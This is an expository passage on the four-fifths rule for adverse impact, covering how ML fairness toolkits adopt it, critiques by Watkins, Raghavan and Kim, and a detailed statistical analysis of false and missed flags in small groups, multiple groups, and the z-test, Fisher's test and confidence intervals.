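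Current documentation varies widely in how it treats the threshold, and Fairlearn's goes furthest in rejecting it. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* has a section headed "The Four Fifths Rule: Often Misapplied", and says that the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law. It also warns that dividing people into finer groups makes the groups smaller and raises the chance that at least one fails a test by accident. Its own code sample happens to illustrate this. The sample has 18 invented cases in groups of four, six and eight, with selection rates of 75%, 50% and 50% and a ratio of 0.67. If the model had rejected one more member of the smallest group, all three rates would have been 50% and the ratio exactly 1.

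A sample audit published with Aequitas covers 7,214 people and applies the 0.8 threshold to selection and four error measures. Only 32 of the people are Asian and 18 are Native American. An error rate is calculated from only part of a group, so if nine of the 18 Native American people truly lacked the predicted property, one more false positive would raise their false positive rate by 11 percentage points. The audit compares each group with the largest one, which for race is African-American.

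Newer packages repeat the older claims or add variations. The documentation for ExFairness calls the 80% rule "a legal standard, not just a statistical measure". In Holistic AI's *Binary Classification*, the acceptable range runs from 0.8 to 1.2 instead of 1.25, the reciprocal of 0.8, so the result can depend on which group the user enters first. For example, selection rates of 41% and 50% give a ratio of 0.82 in one order, which falls within the range, and 1.22 in the other, which falls outside it.

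A few developers have tried to fix the test. pymetrics' *audit-ai* runs a chi-squared test alongside the ratio to account for chance. Users of SolasAI can require a minimum gap in percentage points as well. If they set it at two points, offer rates of 1% and 2.5% do not count as a practically significant disparity, even though the ratio is 0.4. The minimum prevents alarms over tiny differences but does not account for the number of people in each group.

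### What the metric leaves out

In the longer 2024 version of their paper, Watkins and colleagues traced each change that turns the sentence in the federal regulation into Feldman's definition. The table lists the main changes and adds the loss of the exception for small numbers.

| Uniform Guidelines | Classifier metric |
|---|---|
| Agencies generally regard a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio is disparate impact |
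| Hiring, promotion and other employment decisions | Any favourable outcome |
| The group with the highest rate is the denominator | The majority group is the denominator |
| Several racial and ethnic groups | Two groups, or each minority paired with the majority |
| People who applied for a particular job | Whoever is in the dataset |
| An exception for small numbers | No exception |

A two-sided version of the test undoes one of these changes. A ratio passes only if it is between 0.8 and 1.25 (1/0.8), so either group can be the denominator. With two groups, this gives the same result as the federal calculation, except when the ratio is exactly 0.8 or 1.25. With three or more groups, the results may differ, because two minority groups can each pass when compared with the majority but fail when compared with each other.

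Watkins and colleagues object mainly to calling the ratio "disparate impact." The term can mean a body of law, a court's finding that someone has broken it, or the analysis that leads to the finding. Computer scientists added the ratio as a fourth meaning, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a finding. A developer whose software prints "disparate impact: 0.85" may think the legal question is settled. Watkins and colleagues asked the field to stop using the term for the ratio. They also feared that companies would present a passing score as proof of compliance and skip the slower work of finding out why a disparity exists.

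They had no data on whether companies do this, and they conceded that it is hard to show that Feldman's paper caused the toolkits' choices. They also wrote, wrongly, that Feldman and colleagues had adopted the four-fifths figure for "notational convenience only". In the original, that phrase refers to labelling the groups 0 and 1. The argument about the name does not depend on either point. Fairlearn's developers accepted it and say they try to avoid legal terms in their documentation for this reason.

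Raghavan and Kim made two objections. The first is that the rule is not law, so developers who rely on it for legal protection are mistaken. The second is that the ratio is a crude measure that flags some practices it should not and misses others. They compared a highly selective employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so the rule flags only the first. Yet for every 1,000 Black applicants, the gap amounts to 5 jobs at the first employer and 170 at the second. They argued that the first case is therefore not obviously the more serious one.

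### Whether a shared rough threshold is better than none

The practical reply to these critics is that developers need some threshold. Wiśniewski and Biecek argued that hardly any classifier will treat groups exactly alike, so a test has to allow a margin, and 0.8 is one that people already use. Fixing the margin in advance also stops a developer from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results. The case of the data scientist who looked for a threshold when Fairlearn gave none suggests that developers want one.

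If a shared threshold is useful because everyone applies the same standard, different versions of the rule should agree when applied to the same results. Suppose a model selects 50% of the majority, 61% of minority B and 42% of minority C.

| Version | Ratios | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rule | Majority 0.82, C 0.69 | Adverse impact against C |
| Feldman and colleagues | B 1.22, C 0.84 | No disparate impact |
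| Aequitas, with the majority as reference | B 1.22, C 0.84 | Fair |
| Holistic AI, with the majority as reference | B 1.22, C 0.84 | Unfair as between B and the majority |

The four versions give three different answers, and only the federal one identifies the group with the lowest selection rate. Developers could solve this by agreeing on the denominator and the range as well as the four-fifths figure, but they would still be applying the same threshold to 18 people as to 18,000.

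The case for comparing selection rates is stronger than the case for the 0.8 threshold. Raghavan and Kim, despite their criticism, pointed out that such comparisons do not depend on records of who became a good employee. If past managers gave one group unfairly low ratings, a measure that relies on those ratings will miss the unfairness, while selection rates are unaffected by it. Comparing the rates may also push companies to look for better models, because researchers have found that models of similar accuracy can differ widely in how unequally they select. Neither advantage depends on the figure of 0.8, so a developer could get both by reporting the selection rates, the group sizes and the uncertainty in the ratio.

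### Training a model to pass

Employers and courts normally apply the ratio to past decisions, but developers often apply it while building a model. Raghavan and Kim described two ways of doing this. In research papers, the training program searches for the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8, rather than the most accurate model overall. In commercial practice, developers usually train a model, test it, remove the attributes that contribute most to the disparity, and rebuild it until it passes.

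If the developer then evaluates the model by the same ratio, a pass means much less than it would for a model built without the test in mind. Watkins and colleagues cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. This can happen here in at least three ways.

The first is statistical. When raising the ratio lowers accuracy, a program that maximizes accuracy subject to a minimum ratio of 0.8 tends to settle at 0.8. Even if the underlying ratio is 0.8, the observed ratio in a new batch of applicants will fall below 0.8 about half the time. Repeated testing makes matters worse. A model with underlying selection rates of 40% and 28%, a ratio of 0.7, will pass by luck about one time in four when tested on 100 people from each group. If a developer tries five such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least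 one passes is about three in four. Results from models tested on the same people are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but still more than one in four. If the developer then releases a model that passed by luck, its underlying ratio is still 0.7. It would fail on a fresh sample of the same size about three times in four, which is a good reason to keep one aside. In their credit example, Wiśniewski and Biecek measured fairness on their training data, though they advised readers that separate data would be better.

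The second concerns the choice of data. A model's impact ratio depends on who applies. Raghavan and Kim noted that a model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A company that wants to pass can add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data, which raises the ratio without changing the model. If the test also requires statistical significance, the company can use a smaller dataset, in which fewer gaps will be significant. Sometimes there is no obvious applicant pool. When software searches a job platform and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, and the selection rates depend on whether the company counts everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone qualified.

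The third is that the ratio does not measure accuracy. A model that selects people at random is useless to an employer, but its underlying ratio is 1, so it will easily pass in a large sample. In groups of ten, if it selects half of each group on average, it matches the coin-tossing example and will fall below 0.8 more than half the time. Fairlearn's guide quotes a less extreme case from a textbook, in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate but picks carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The ratio is 1, but the second group's hires will probably perform worse, and the company's records will then seem to show that the group is less able.

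Industrial psychologists also considered the four-fifths ratio when designing hiring tests, but they usually weighed it against evidence that a test predicts job performance, and could reject a test that met the ratio for a bad reason. Software that automatically enforces the ratio removes much of that judgment. Raghavan and Kim proposed that developers also report, before release, how accurate a model is overall and within each group, and whether the same score corresponds to the same later performance in different groups. Developers can do this because their training data records how people performed, whereas an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The records may be biased, and future applicants may differ from past ones, so Raghavan and Kim argued that passing this fuller audit should not protect a company from a later lawsuit.

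## Mathematical analysis of the ratio when groups are small

Anyone who compares an observed impact ratio with 0.8, in court or while training a model, needs to know how much that ratio can vary by chance. This can be calculated for any assumed selection rates and group sizes. With a few dozen applicants, chance can easily produce a ratio of 0.7 or 1.3 even when the underlying selection rates are equal.

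### One hire can reverse the verdict

Question 20 of the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) describes an employer that selects 3 of 20 men (15%) and 1 of 10 women (10%). The ratio is 0.67, so the rule indicates adverse impact against women. If the employer had selected one more woman and one fewer man, the rates would have been 20% for women and 10% for men. The ratio would then have been 0.50, indicating adverse impact against men.

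No acceptable result lies between these two. The table lists every way to divide four jobs among these applicants, with the probability of each if the employer chose at random.

| Women hired | Men hired | Women's rate | Men's rate | Impact ratio | Adverse impact against | Probability in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 20% | 0 | Women | 18% |
| 1 | 3 | 10% | 15% | 0.67 | Women | 42% |
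| 2 | 2 | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | Men | 31% |
| 3 | 1 | 30% | 5% | 0.17 | Men | 9% |
| 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0 | Men | 1% |

Equal rates would require hiring one and a third women, so a perfectly fair lottery fails the four-fifths test every time.

The agencies said they would not ask this employer to validate its procedure without more information, such as selection rates over a longer period. Question 21 contains their general exception for cases where one different hire would reverse the gap. It covers the second and third rows of the table but not the first, because swapping one man for a woman there would still leave women with the lower rate (10% against 15%). Even with the exception, the lottery would fail about 27% of the time.

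### The variance of the ratio

Listing every outcome becomes tedious as the groups grow, but a short formula shows roughly how much the ratio varies. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because it places equal disparities in opposite directions at equal distances from 0. For example, a ratio of 0.8 and its reciprocal, 1.25, describe the same disparity in opposite directions but are not equally far from 1. Their logarithms are −0.223 and +0.223.

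Suppose group 1 has n1 applicants and an underlying selection rate of p1, and group 2 has n2 applicants and a rate of p2.

1. If each selection is independent of the others, the observed rate in group 1 has a variance of p1(1−p1)/n1. Variance is the square of the standard deviation.
2. A small change in the rate changes its logarithm by about that change divided by p1. The variance of the logarithm is therefore about p1(1−p1)/n1 divided by p1², which simplifies to (1−p1)/(n1p1).
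3. The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms. When the two groups are independent, the variances add up.

The result is

variance of the log ratio ≈ (1−p1)/(n1p1) + (1−p2)/(n2p2).

The denominator n1p1 is the expected number of selections from group 1. When selection is rare, 1−p1 is close to 1, so the group's term is roughly one divided by that number. A group of 1,000 with a 1% selection rate and a group of 100 with a 10% rate both yield about ten selections, and the larger group's rate is slightly less reliable in relative terms. The numerator, 1−p1, matters mainly when selection is common. If 90% of applicants are selected, it is 0.1, and the term is small even for a small group.

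Medical researchers call the same ratio the risk ratio and use it to compare how often people with and without some exposure fall ill. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), a review of the legal and statistical literature, traces the use of logarithms for impact ratios in hiring to a 2000 paper by Morris and Lobsenz.

### False flags with 20 and 80 applicants

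If a minority group has 20 applicants and a majority group has 80, both with an underlying selection rate of 50%, the two terms of the formula are 0.5/10 = 0.05 and 0.5/40 = 0.0125. Their sum is 0.0625, so the standard deviation of the log ratio is √0.0625 = 0.25. Because the underlying rates are equal, the log ratio is centred on zero, and the four-fifths threshold, ln 0.8 = −0.223, is 0.89 standard deviations below that. A normally distributed quantity falls at least that far below its mean about 19% of the time, so about one in five audits of groups this size will flag a disparity against the minority when there is none.

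One can check this by adding up the exact binomial probabilities of every pair of counts that gives a ratio below 0.8. The last column also includes flags for disparities against the majority group, which the federal rule allows.

| Underlying rate in both groups | Minority flagged, by the formula | Minority flagged, exact | Either group flagged, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 33% | 63% |
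| 50% | 19% | 19% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

At a 20% selection rate, the federal calculation indicates adverse impact against one group or the other in nearly two-thirds of audits of a procedure that treats both alike. The minority group contributes four-fifths of the variance, because the employer expects to select only four people from it, compared with 16 from the majority.

The low rate of false flags at a 90% selection rate offers limited reassurance, because when most people pass, the ratio barely responds to differences between the groups' failure rates. This is also why the four-fifths rule did not flag the disparity in the Boston hair tests. If the auditor compared rejection rates instead, the same decisions would give a ratio below 0.8 about three-quarters of the time, since the employer expects to reject only two people from the minority group.

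The ratio becomes less stable as selection becomes rarer, because random variation in the observed rates grows relative to the rates. An employer that hires 2% of applicants needs far more applicants for a reliable ratio than one that hires half. A given difference in percentage points, however, is easier to detect when selection is rare. Raghavan and Kim note that a significance test needs less data to distinguish rates of 0.1% and 5.1% than rates of 50% and 55%, because observed rates vary least near 0% and 100%.

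### Where the formula fails

At a rate of 90%, the formula understates false flags against the minority by a factor of three. It treats the log ratio as symmetrical, but a rate of 90% can rise by only ten percentage points and can fall much further. A common rule of thumb, repeated in *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*, is to trust the normal curve only if a group can expect at least five successes and five failures. Here the minority can expect only two failures. But the rule of thumb also rules out the normal curve at 20%, where the minority can expect four successes and the formula is almost exactly right.

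The formula also does not account for the number of people selected being a whole number. Suppose the majority in the 20% case were so large that its observed rate was exactly 20%. Removing that source of chance would raise false flags against the minority from 33% to 41%, whereas the formula gives a fall to 31%. Four selections out of 20 would match the majority's rate, but three would give a rate of 15% and a ratio of 0.75, so the minority would fail whenever fewer than four of its members were selected. The direction of the error depends on where the possible counts lie relative to the threshold. With two groups of ten and a 50% rate, as in the coin tosses described earlier, the formula overestimates the share of trials flagged, giving 62% when the exact figure is 56%.

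The worst case is when nobody in a group is selected, because the observed ratio is then 0 however small the group is, its logarithm is undefined, and putting the observed rates into the variance formula means dividing by zero. The chance that a group of n people with selection rate p gets no selections is (1−p)^n, which is 36% for 20 people at a 5% selection rate.

A City of Urbana (2014) report on hiring an arborist shows how uninformative the ratio can be when a group is small. The city selected 5 of 17 men and did not select the only woman, so the ratio for women was 0. Picking five of the 18 people at random would leave her out 72% of the time. If the city had picked her and four men, the women's rate would have been 100% and the men's 24%, and the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. With only one woman in the pool, the rule flags any outcome unless the employer selects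 nobody, or selects her and at least 80% of the men.

Statisticians sometimes avoid zeros by adding 0.5 to each of the four cells of the table. In Urbana's case, this would make the women's rate 0.5/2 and the men's 5.5/18, for a ratio of 0.82. This arbitrary correction would move the ratio from the lowest possible value to a pass, which is a reason to distrust both numbers.

### Missed disparities

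The rule can also miss real differences when groups are small. Suppose the underlying rate is 35% for the minority of 20 and 50% for the majority of 80, a ratio of 0.7. The variance of the log ratio is 0.65/7 + 0.5/40 = 0.105, and the standard deviation is 0.32. The logarithm of 0.7 is −0.357, which is 0.41 standard deviations below the logarithm of 0.8, −0.223. The formula and the exact calculation both give an observed ratio for the minority of 0.8 or higher in 34% of audits. In about 2% of audits, the federal rule will indicate adverse impact against the majority.

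A flag against the minority is weak evidence that the underlying rates differ. It appears in about 66% of audits when the underlying ratio is 0.7 and in 19% when the rates are equal, so it is about three and a half times as likely in the first case. The probability that a flag is correct also depends on how common such disparities are. If 20 of every 100 procedures had an underlying ratio of 0.7 and the other 80 had equal rates, an auditor could expect about 13 correct flags and 15 false ones.

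Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A threshold of 0.6 would reduce false flags against the minority from 19% to about 4%, but it would miss the disparity between the 35% and 50% rates about two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Only more data reduces both errors. With groups of 200 and 800 applicants, the original 0.8 threshold would produce false flags against the minority in well under 1% of audits and miss the disparity in about 10%.

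### Underlying ratios near 0.8

When the underlying ratio is exactly 0.8, more data does not help, because observed ratios fall above and below 0.8 about equally often at any sample size. The next table uses the formula to show how often the rule would flag the disadvantaged group when the other group's rate is 50%.

| Underlying ratio | 100 in each group | 1,000 in each group | 10,000 in each group |
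|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.90 | 21% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 0.85 | 35% | 11% | almost never |
| 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 79% | 99% | almost always |

When a procedure's underlying ratio is exactly at the 0.80 threshold, neither passing nor failing it is really a mistake, but two separate audits would disagree half the time, even with 10,000 people in each group. Larger samples narrow the range of underlying ratios for which audits often disagree. With 100 people in each group the range is wide, and a procedure with an underlying ratio of 0.85 fails more than a third of the time.

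Verdicts near a threshold can also change for reasons unrelated to who applied. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, with pass-fail verdicts based on a gap threshold of 0.05. Verdicts changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the bootstrap interval, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, included the threshold, and in none of the 43 cases where it did not. This comparison was made after the results were known, and many of the verdicts came from the same records, so the exact proportions deserve little weight.

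The same audits calculated selection rates only for groups with at least 100 records. That is a sensible minimum, but it is too small for the four-fifths rule when selection rates are low. With two groups of 100 and an underlying rate of 20% in both, the rule would still flag one of them more than 40% of the time.

### More groups, lower ratios

The calculations so far involve two groups. An employer with several racial groups divides each group's rate by the highest observed rate, which will usually be high partly by luck. If five groups of 100 all have an underlying rate of 50%, the highest observed rate will average about 56%. Four-fifths of 56% is about 45%, and the lowest observed rate will often fall below that.

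*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination in decisions by AI agents, includes a proof of the general principle. If k observations come from the same distribution, with F(x) as the probability that an observation is at most x, then the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is

∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx.

The first two terms give the probability that the highest observation exceeds x, and the last is the probability that all the observations do. The difference is the probability that x lies between the lowest and the highest, and integrating it over x gives the expected gap. The gap can only grow with k, because another observation can't bring the highest and lowest closer together. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap among six groups is 2.25 times the expected gap between two. An earlier draft of *AgentFairBench* didn't account for this. It compared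 the spread across six groups with the random difference between two runs, which made a disparity appear where there might be none.

When groups of 100 have selection rates of 50%, the standard deviation of each group's log rate is about 0.1. Multiplying this by the expected range of a standard normal sample, with one draw per group, gives the typical gap between the highest and lowest log rates. Exponentiating the negative of that gap gives the typical worst ratio in the table. The probabilities of a flag are exact.

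| Number of groups | Typical worst ratio | Audits with a worst ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 85% |

With five groups, the typical worst ratio is already below four-fifths, although no group has any real disadvantage.

Choosing the reference group in advance makes a failure less likely. If an auditor compared each of the other four groups with it and looked only for ratios below 0.8, at least one would fail about 17% of the time instead of half the time. But this comparison would miss a disparity against the reference group or between two of the other groups.

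The problem is worse for intersectional subgroups, such as Black women or Hispanic men, which are smaller and more numerous than the groups they come from. Dividing each group in the five-group example equally by sex splits the 500 applicants into ten groups of 50. If every underlying rate is still 50%, the worst ratio will fall below 0.8 in 98% of audits.

The agencies did not require comparisons between subgroups defined by both race and sex. According to the EEOC commentary, they reasoned that a neutral, objective procedure without adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have adverse impact on a subgroup. It can still occur. Suppose a procedure selects 30% of Black women and white men but 50% of Black men and white women, and the four subgroups are equal in size. The overall rate is then 40% for both races and both sexes, but the ratio of the lower subgroup rate to the higher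 is 0.6, which an auditor would see only by examining the subgroups separately.

The rule will detect that disparity if the subgroups are large, but no result can establish it if they are very small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how high a subgroup's rejection rate must be, given its size and the overall rejection rate, for the disparity to be significant at the 5% level. Below a certain size, even 100% is not high enough. The simplest version of this calculation assumes that the overall selection rate is known. If it is 20%, a subgroup of 13 has a 5.5% chance of getting no selections by luck alone, so even total exclusion would not be significant. With 14 people the chance falls to 4.4%. If the selection rate is 5%, the subgroup would need 59 people for total exclusion to be significant. The four-fifths rule has no minimum size, so a subgroup of one person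 who is rejected would have a ratio of 0.

### Greenberg and Boardman in 1979

Statisticians pointed out the problem within a year of the rule's adoption. In *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, Greenberg (1979) calculated both kinds of error for two and three groups over a range of underlying pass rates. He concluded that the rule would miss many cases of discrimination and flag fair procedures as discriminatory "a substantial fraction of the time".

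Greenberg also calculated, for up to ten groups, how many applicants each group needs to keep chance alone from pushing the expected lowest selection rate below four-fifths of the expected highest. Under a normal approximation with a 50% selection rate, each group needs about 26 people if there are two groups, 110 if there are five and 190 if there are ten. At a 20% selection rate, each figure is four times as large. These minimums are lenient because they only bring the ratio of the expected rates up to four-fifths. Two groups of 26 with the same underlying 50% rate would still fail the rule about 40% of the time.

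Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, computed exact probabilities for the case where the employer decides beforehand how many people to select. Summarising the results in *Use of Statistical Evidence in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, Vining, McPhillips and Boardman (1986) wrote that the rule is very likely to condemn innocent employers when samples are small and to clear discriminating ones when samples are large.

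The second half of that summary seems to contradict the calculations above, in which larger samples made missed disparities rarer, but the two define a missed disparity differently. Greenberg used equal pass probabilities for all groups as the baseline, so the rule should detect any real difference. If the underlying ratio is 0.9, a large sample will almost always produce an observed ratio above 0.8, and the rule will miss the disparity by this definition. If only underlying ratios below 0.8 count as disparities, the same result is correct. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance on the observed ratio but doesn't show whether 0.8 is the right threshold.

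Greenberg's calculations are also not enough to support his conclusion about how many cases the rule would miss or wrongly flag. They give the probability of an error for a given pair of selection rates, but estimating the number of employers affected also requires knowing how common each pair of rates is.

Vining and colleagues compared the four-fifths rule with a test of statistical significance and reported that the two are equally strict when an employer selects about 200 people. The four-fifths rule is stricter on employers who select fewer people, and the significance test is stricter on those who select more. The number at which they match depends on the selection rates. For two groups of equal size, a ratio of 0.8 becomes significant at the 5% level at roughly 170 selections if the higher selection rate is 50%, and at nearly 300 if that rate is 5%.

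### When the number of places is fixed

The binomial calculations let the total number of selections vary. This fits a classifier with a cut-off score, which might pass 45 people one month and 55 the next. An employer with exactly 50 jobs has a fixed total, as in Boardman's situation, so each job given to one group leaves one fewer for the other.

For groups of 20 and 80, fixing the number of places hardly changes the standard deviation of the log ratio, which stays at about 0.25 if half the applicants succeed. But far fewer outcomes are possible, so the chance of a false flag depends heavily on the exact number of places. If an employer fills 50 places by lottery, the rule will indicate adverse impact against one group or the other 45% of the time, compared with 32% for 51 places. The difference comes from the outcome in which the minority gets 12 places. With 50 places, the selection rates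 are then 60% and 47.5%, and the ratio is 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold. With 51, the majority's rate rises to 48.75% and the ratio to 0.81, just above it.

This example also supports the view of Vining and colleagues that the one-person exception makes little difference in practice. With 50 places, the rule flags a disparity when the minority gets eight or fewer. If the minority gets eight, one more place would raise its rate to 45%, still below the majority's 51%, so the exception does not apply. It does not apply to any of the other flagged outcomes either, although chance still produces a flag nearly half the time. When the employer had four jobs, the exception excused the two most likely outcomes.

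Real hiring often fits neither model neatly. According to a summary by Mitratech, a seller of recruiting software, Collins and Morris (2008) distinguished three cases: the group sizes and the number of selections are both fixed in advance, only one of them is, or neither is. They argued that the first case is rare in employment data. Even when an employer has a set number of promotions, earlier screening has usually decided who the candidates are. An employer may also consider its own staff first and then turn to outsiders if it can't fill the job, so neither the pool nor the number chosen from it was fixed in advance.

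### Whether selections are independent

Both models assume that applicants' results are independent, apart from any limit on places. If a group's applicants come from the same training courses or through the same recruiters, they may succeed or fail together. A group of 20 then provides less information than 20 unrelated applicants would.

Suppose applicants arrive in batches of five, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of a group's selection rate rises by a factor of 1 + (5−1) × 0.2, or 1.8, so a group of 20 provides about as much information as 11 independent applicants. If this applies to both the minority of 20 and the majority of 80, the formula's estimate of the rate of false flags against the minority rises from 19% to about 25% at a 50% selection rate.

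Repeated records have a similar effect, as the police department argued about its annual hair tests in *Jones v. City of Boston*. One comparison in *Same Model, Different People* uses 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other, from only 38 and 24 patients respectively. An auditor who counts each readmission as a separate person will overestimate how much the data can show.

Some also object to applying probability at all when the data include everyone. If an employer had 30 applicants and the question is only how it treated those 30, the observed rates are the true ones and there is nothing to estimate. Vining and colleagues accepted this, but thought that statistical inference is appropriate if the decisions come from a policy applied to random inputs, or if the data can represent a longer period. A classifier that will score other applicants meets the first condition. For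 a single round of promotions under a manager who has since left, the ratio may describe exactly what happened but be of no use in predicting other decisions.

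## Simulation studies of the rule and of the tests used beside it

The formulas in the previous section cover one decision about each applicant and one comparison of the ratio with 0.8. Hiring often has several stages, and auditors often run a significance test as well. Researchers have used simulations to study these more complicated procedures.

### Two-stage hiring with identical groups

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated hiring with two hurdles, where only applicants who passed the first went on to the second. In the first part of the study, minority and majority scores came from identical populations, so any gap in selection rates was due to chance. The pools had 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants. In pools of 200 with 12% minority applicants and selection rates of 10% or 30%, the four-fifths rule falsely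 indicated adverse impact 10% to 35% of the time. False flags were a particular problem in pools of 200 to 400 with fewer than 50 hires.

This part of the study did not strictly need a simulation, because if the groups do not differ, the final hires amount to a random draw from the pool, however many hurdles there are. If an employer fills 20 jobs at random from 24 minority and 176 majority applicants, minority applicants get fewer than two jobs about 27% of the time, which puts the ratio below 0.8.

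Roth and colleagues then added a significance test whenever the ratio fell below 0.8, and report that this eliminated many of the false flags. In the lottery for 20 jobs, it would eliminate all the false flags against the minority, but only because the test is too weak to detect even total exclusion. A lottery gives the minority no jobs about 7% of the time, so that outcome would not be significant at the 5% level.

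Simulation was more useful in the second part, where the groups had different average scores. Roth and colleagues took the differences from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. An employer using a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview violated the four-fifths rule in about 75% of the simulations. Adding a significance test reduced the number of flags only somewhat. Most of the flags reflected real differences in the underlying scores rather than chance. But an employer can't tell from a flag alone whether it comes from chance, a difference in scores, an unfair process or a mixture of these.

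The 75% figure applies to employers whose applicants and tests resemble the simulated ones. Simulated applicants don't choose where to apply or hear about a job from the same recruiter, and simulated employers never make exceptions for a candidate they like. The simulation can't show why the scores differ or whether the test predicts job performance. It also can't show how common fair procedures are among real employers, because the researcher sets how common they are in the simulation.

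### The z-test, Fisher's exact test and the mid-p correction

Roth and colleagues used Fisher's exact test for the smaller pools and a chi-squared test for the pools of 2,000. In small samples, the choice of test can change the result. Suppose an employer selects 6 of 20 minority applicants (30%) and 40 of 80 majority applicants (50%), for an impact ratio of 0.60.

The two-proportion z-test measures the gap between the rates in standard deviations, the unit that courts have used since the 1970s.

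1. Combine the groups to get an overall selection rate: 46/100 = 46%.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the gap if both groups had that underlying rate: √(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/20 + 1/80)) = 0.125.
3. Divide the observed gap by it: 0.20/0.125 = 1.6.

If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. This probability, the p-value, is above 5%, so the gap is not statistically significant, although the ratio is far below 0.8.

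The z-test relies on a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate in small samples. Fisher's exact test instead treats the group sizes and the number of places as fixed and calculates the probability of each outcome under random selection. If 46 places went to these 100 applicants at random, the minority would get six or fewer about 8.7% of the time. Results at least as unlikely in the other direction (13 or more minority selections) would occur about 4.9% of the time. The p-value is the sum, 13.6%.

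Statisticians call Fisher's test conservative because it usually produces fewer false alarms than its nominal 5%, which also means it misses more real differences. This happens because the counts are whole numbers, so only a few p-values are possible. If two groups of ten compete for four places, the most lopsided result gives all four to one group and has a p-value of 8.7%, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. With ten places, some results are significant, but the test rejects only 2.3% of fair lotteries, because the next possible cut-off would reject 17.9%.

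Lancaster's mid-p correction reduces this by counting only half the probability of the observed result. In the example, the probability of exactly six minority selections is 5.7%, so the correction lowers the p-value from 13.6% to 10.7%, almost the same as the z-test's. The table also shows exact false-alarm rates for two groups of ten that both have an underlying selection rate of 50%.

| Method | 6 of 20 against 40 of 80 | False alarms, two groups of ten |
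|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio 0.60, flagged | 56% |
| z-test | p = 10.8%, not significant | 4.2% |
| Fisher's exact test | p = 13.6%, not significant | 1.3% |
| Fisher's test with mid-p | p = 10.7%, not significant | 4.2% |

Collins and Morris (2008) compared significance tests by simulation, mainly in small samples. The z-test kept its false-alarm rate reasonably close to 5% except in extremely small samples. They advised against Fisher's test because it was too conservative and detected far fewer real differences. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* quotes their conclusion that continued use of the z-test is "reasonably well justified". *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact* (Biddle and Morris, 2011) found that the mid-p version outperformed the ordinary Fisher test in most conditions typical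 of hiring data. The mid-p version also controlled false alarms better than the z-test in very small samples, though it sometimes detected slightly fewer real differences.

Some statisticians defend Fisher's test, arguing that its critics let the number of selections vary when they should hold it fixed, and give too much weight to an arbitrary 5% threshold. The first argument has some merit here. With exactly 46 places for the groups of 20 and 80, Fisher's test rejects 4.5% of fair lotteries, which is close to 5%. But a classifier with a cut-off score has no fixed number of places, and in groups of ten the test loses a lot of power.

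Choosing a different test does not make up for a lack of data. Collins and Morris found that every test they tried had low power, meaning it was unlikely to detect a real difference. If two groups of ten have underlying rates of 30% and 50%, the z-test detects the difference about 13% of the time and Fisher's test about 5%.

### A confidence interval for the ratio

The p-value of 11% means that chance could plausibly explain the gap between 6 of 20 and 40 of 80, but it doesn't measure how large the underlying disparity might be. Morris and Lobsenz (2000) proposed reporting the impact ratio with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the underlying ratio in 95% of repeated samples. Their method uses the variance of the log ratio, estimated by substituting the observed rates for the unknown ones.

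1. Take the logarithm of the ratio: ln 0.60 = −0.511.
2. Calculate its standard deviation: √(0.7/6 + 0.5/40) = 0.359.
3. Go 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, from −1.215 to 0.194.
4. Convert back to ratios, which gives 0.30 to 1.21.

The data are therefore compatible with a procedure that selects minority applicants at less than a third of the majority's rate, and with one that selects them at a rate a fifth higher than the majority's. With the same two rates and twice as many applicants, the interval would no longer include 1. Its upper end would fall just below 0.8 with six times as many applicants (120 and 480).

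A second employer selects 4,500 of 10,000 minority applicants and 5,000 of 10,000 majority applicants. The ratio is 0.90, the gap is about 7 standard deviations, and the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.93. The underlying rates almost certainly differ, but their ratio is almost certainly above 0.8. A reader could not learn both facts from the ratio alone or the p-value alone.

The log-ratio interval and the z-test use different approximations, so they can disagree in borderline cases. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* compared the two on income data for the 50 states, using one-sided limits, and found conflicting results in 21 of 1,500 cases, all with samples of 10 to 52 households. It still recommends the log-ratio interval for small samples, because an interval calculated directly from the ratio behaves erratically at those sizes.

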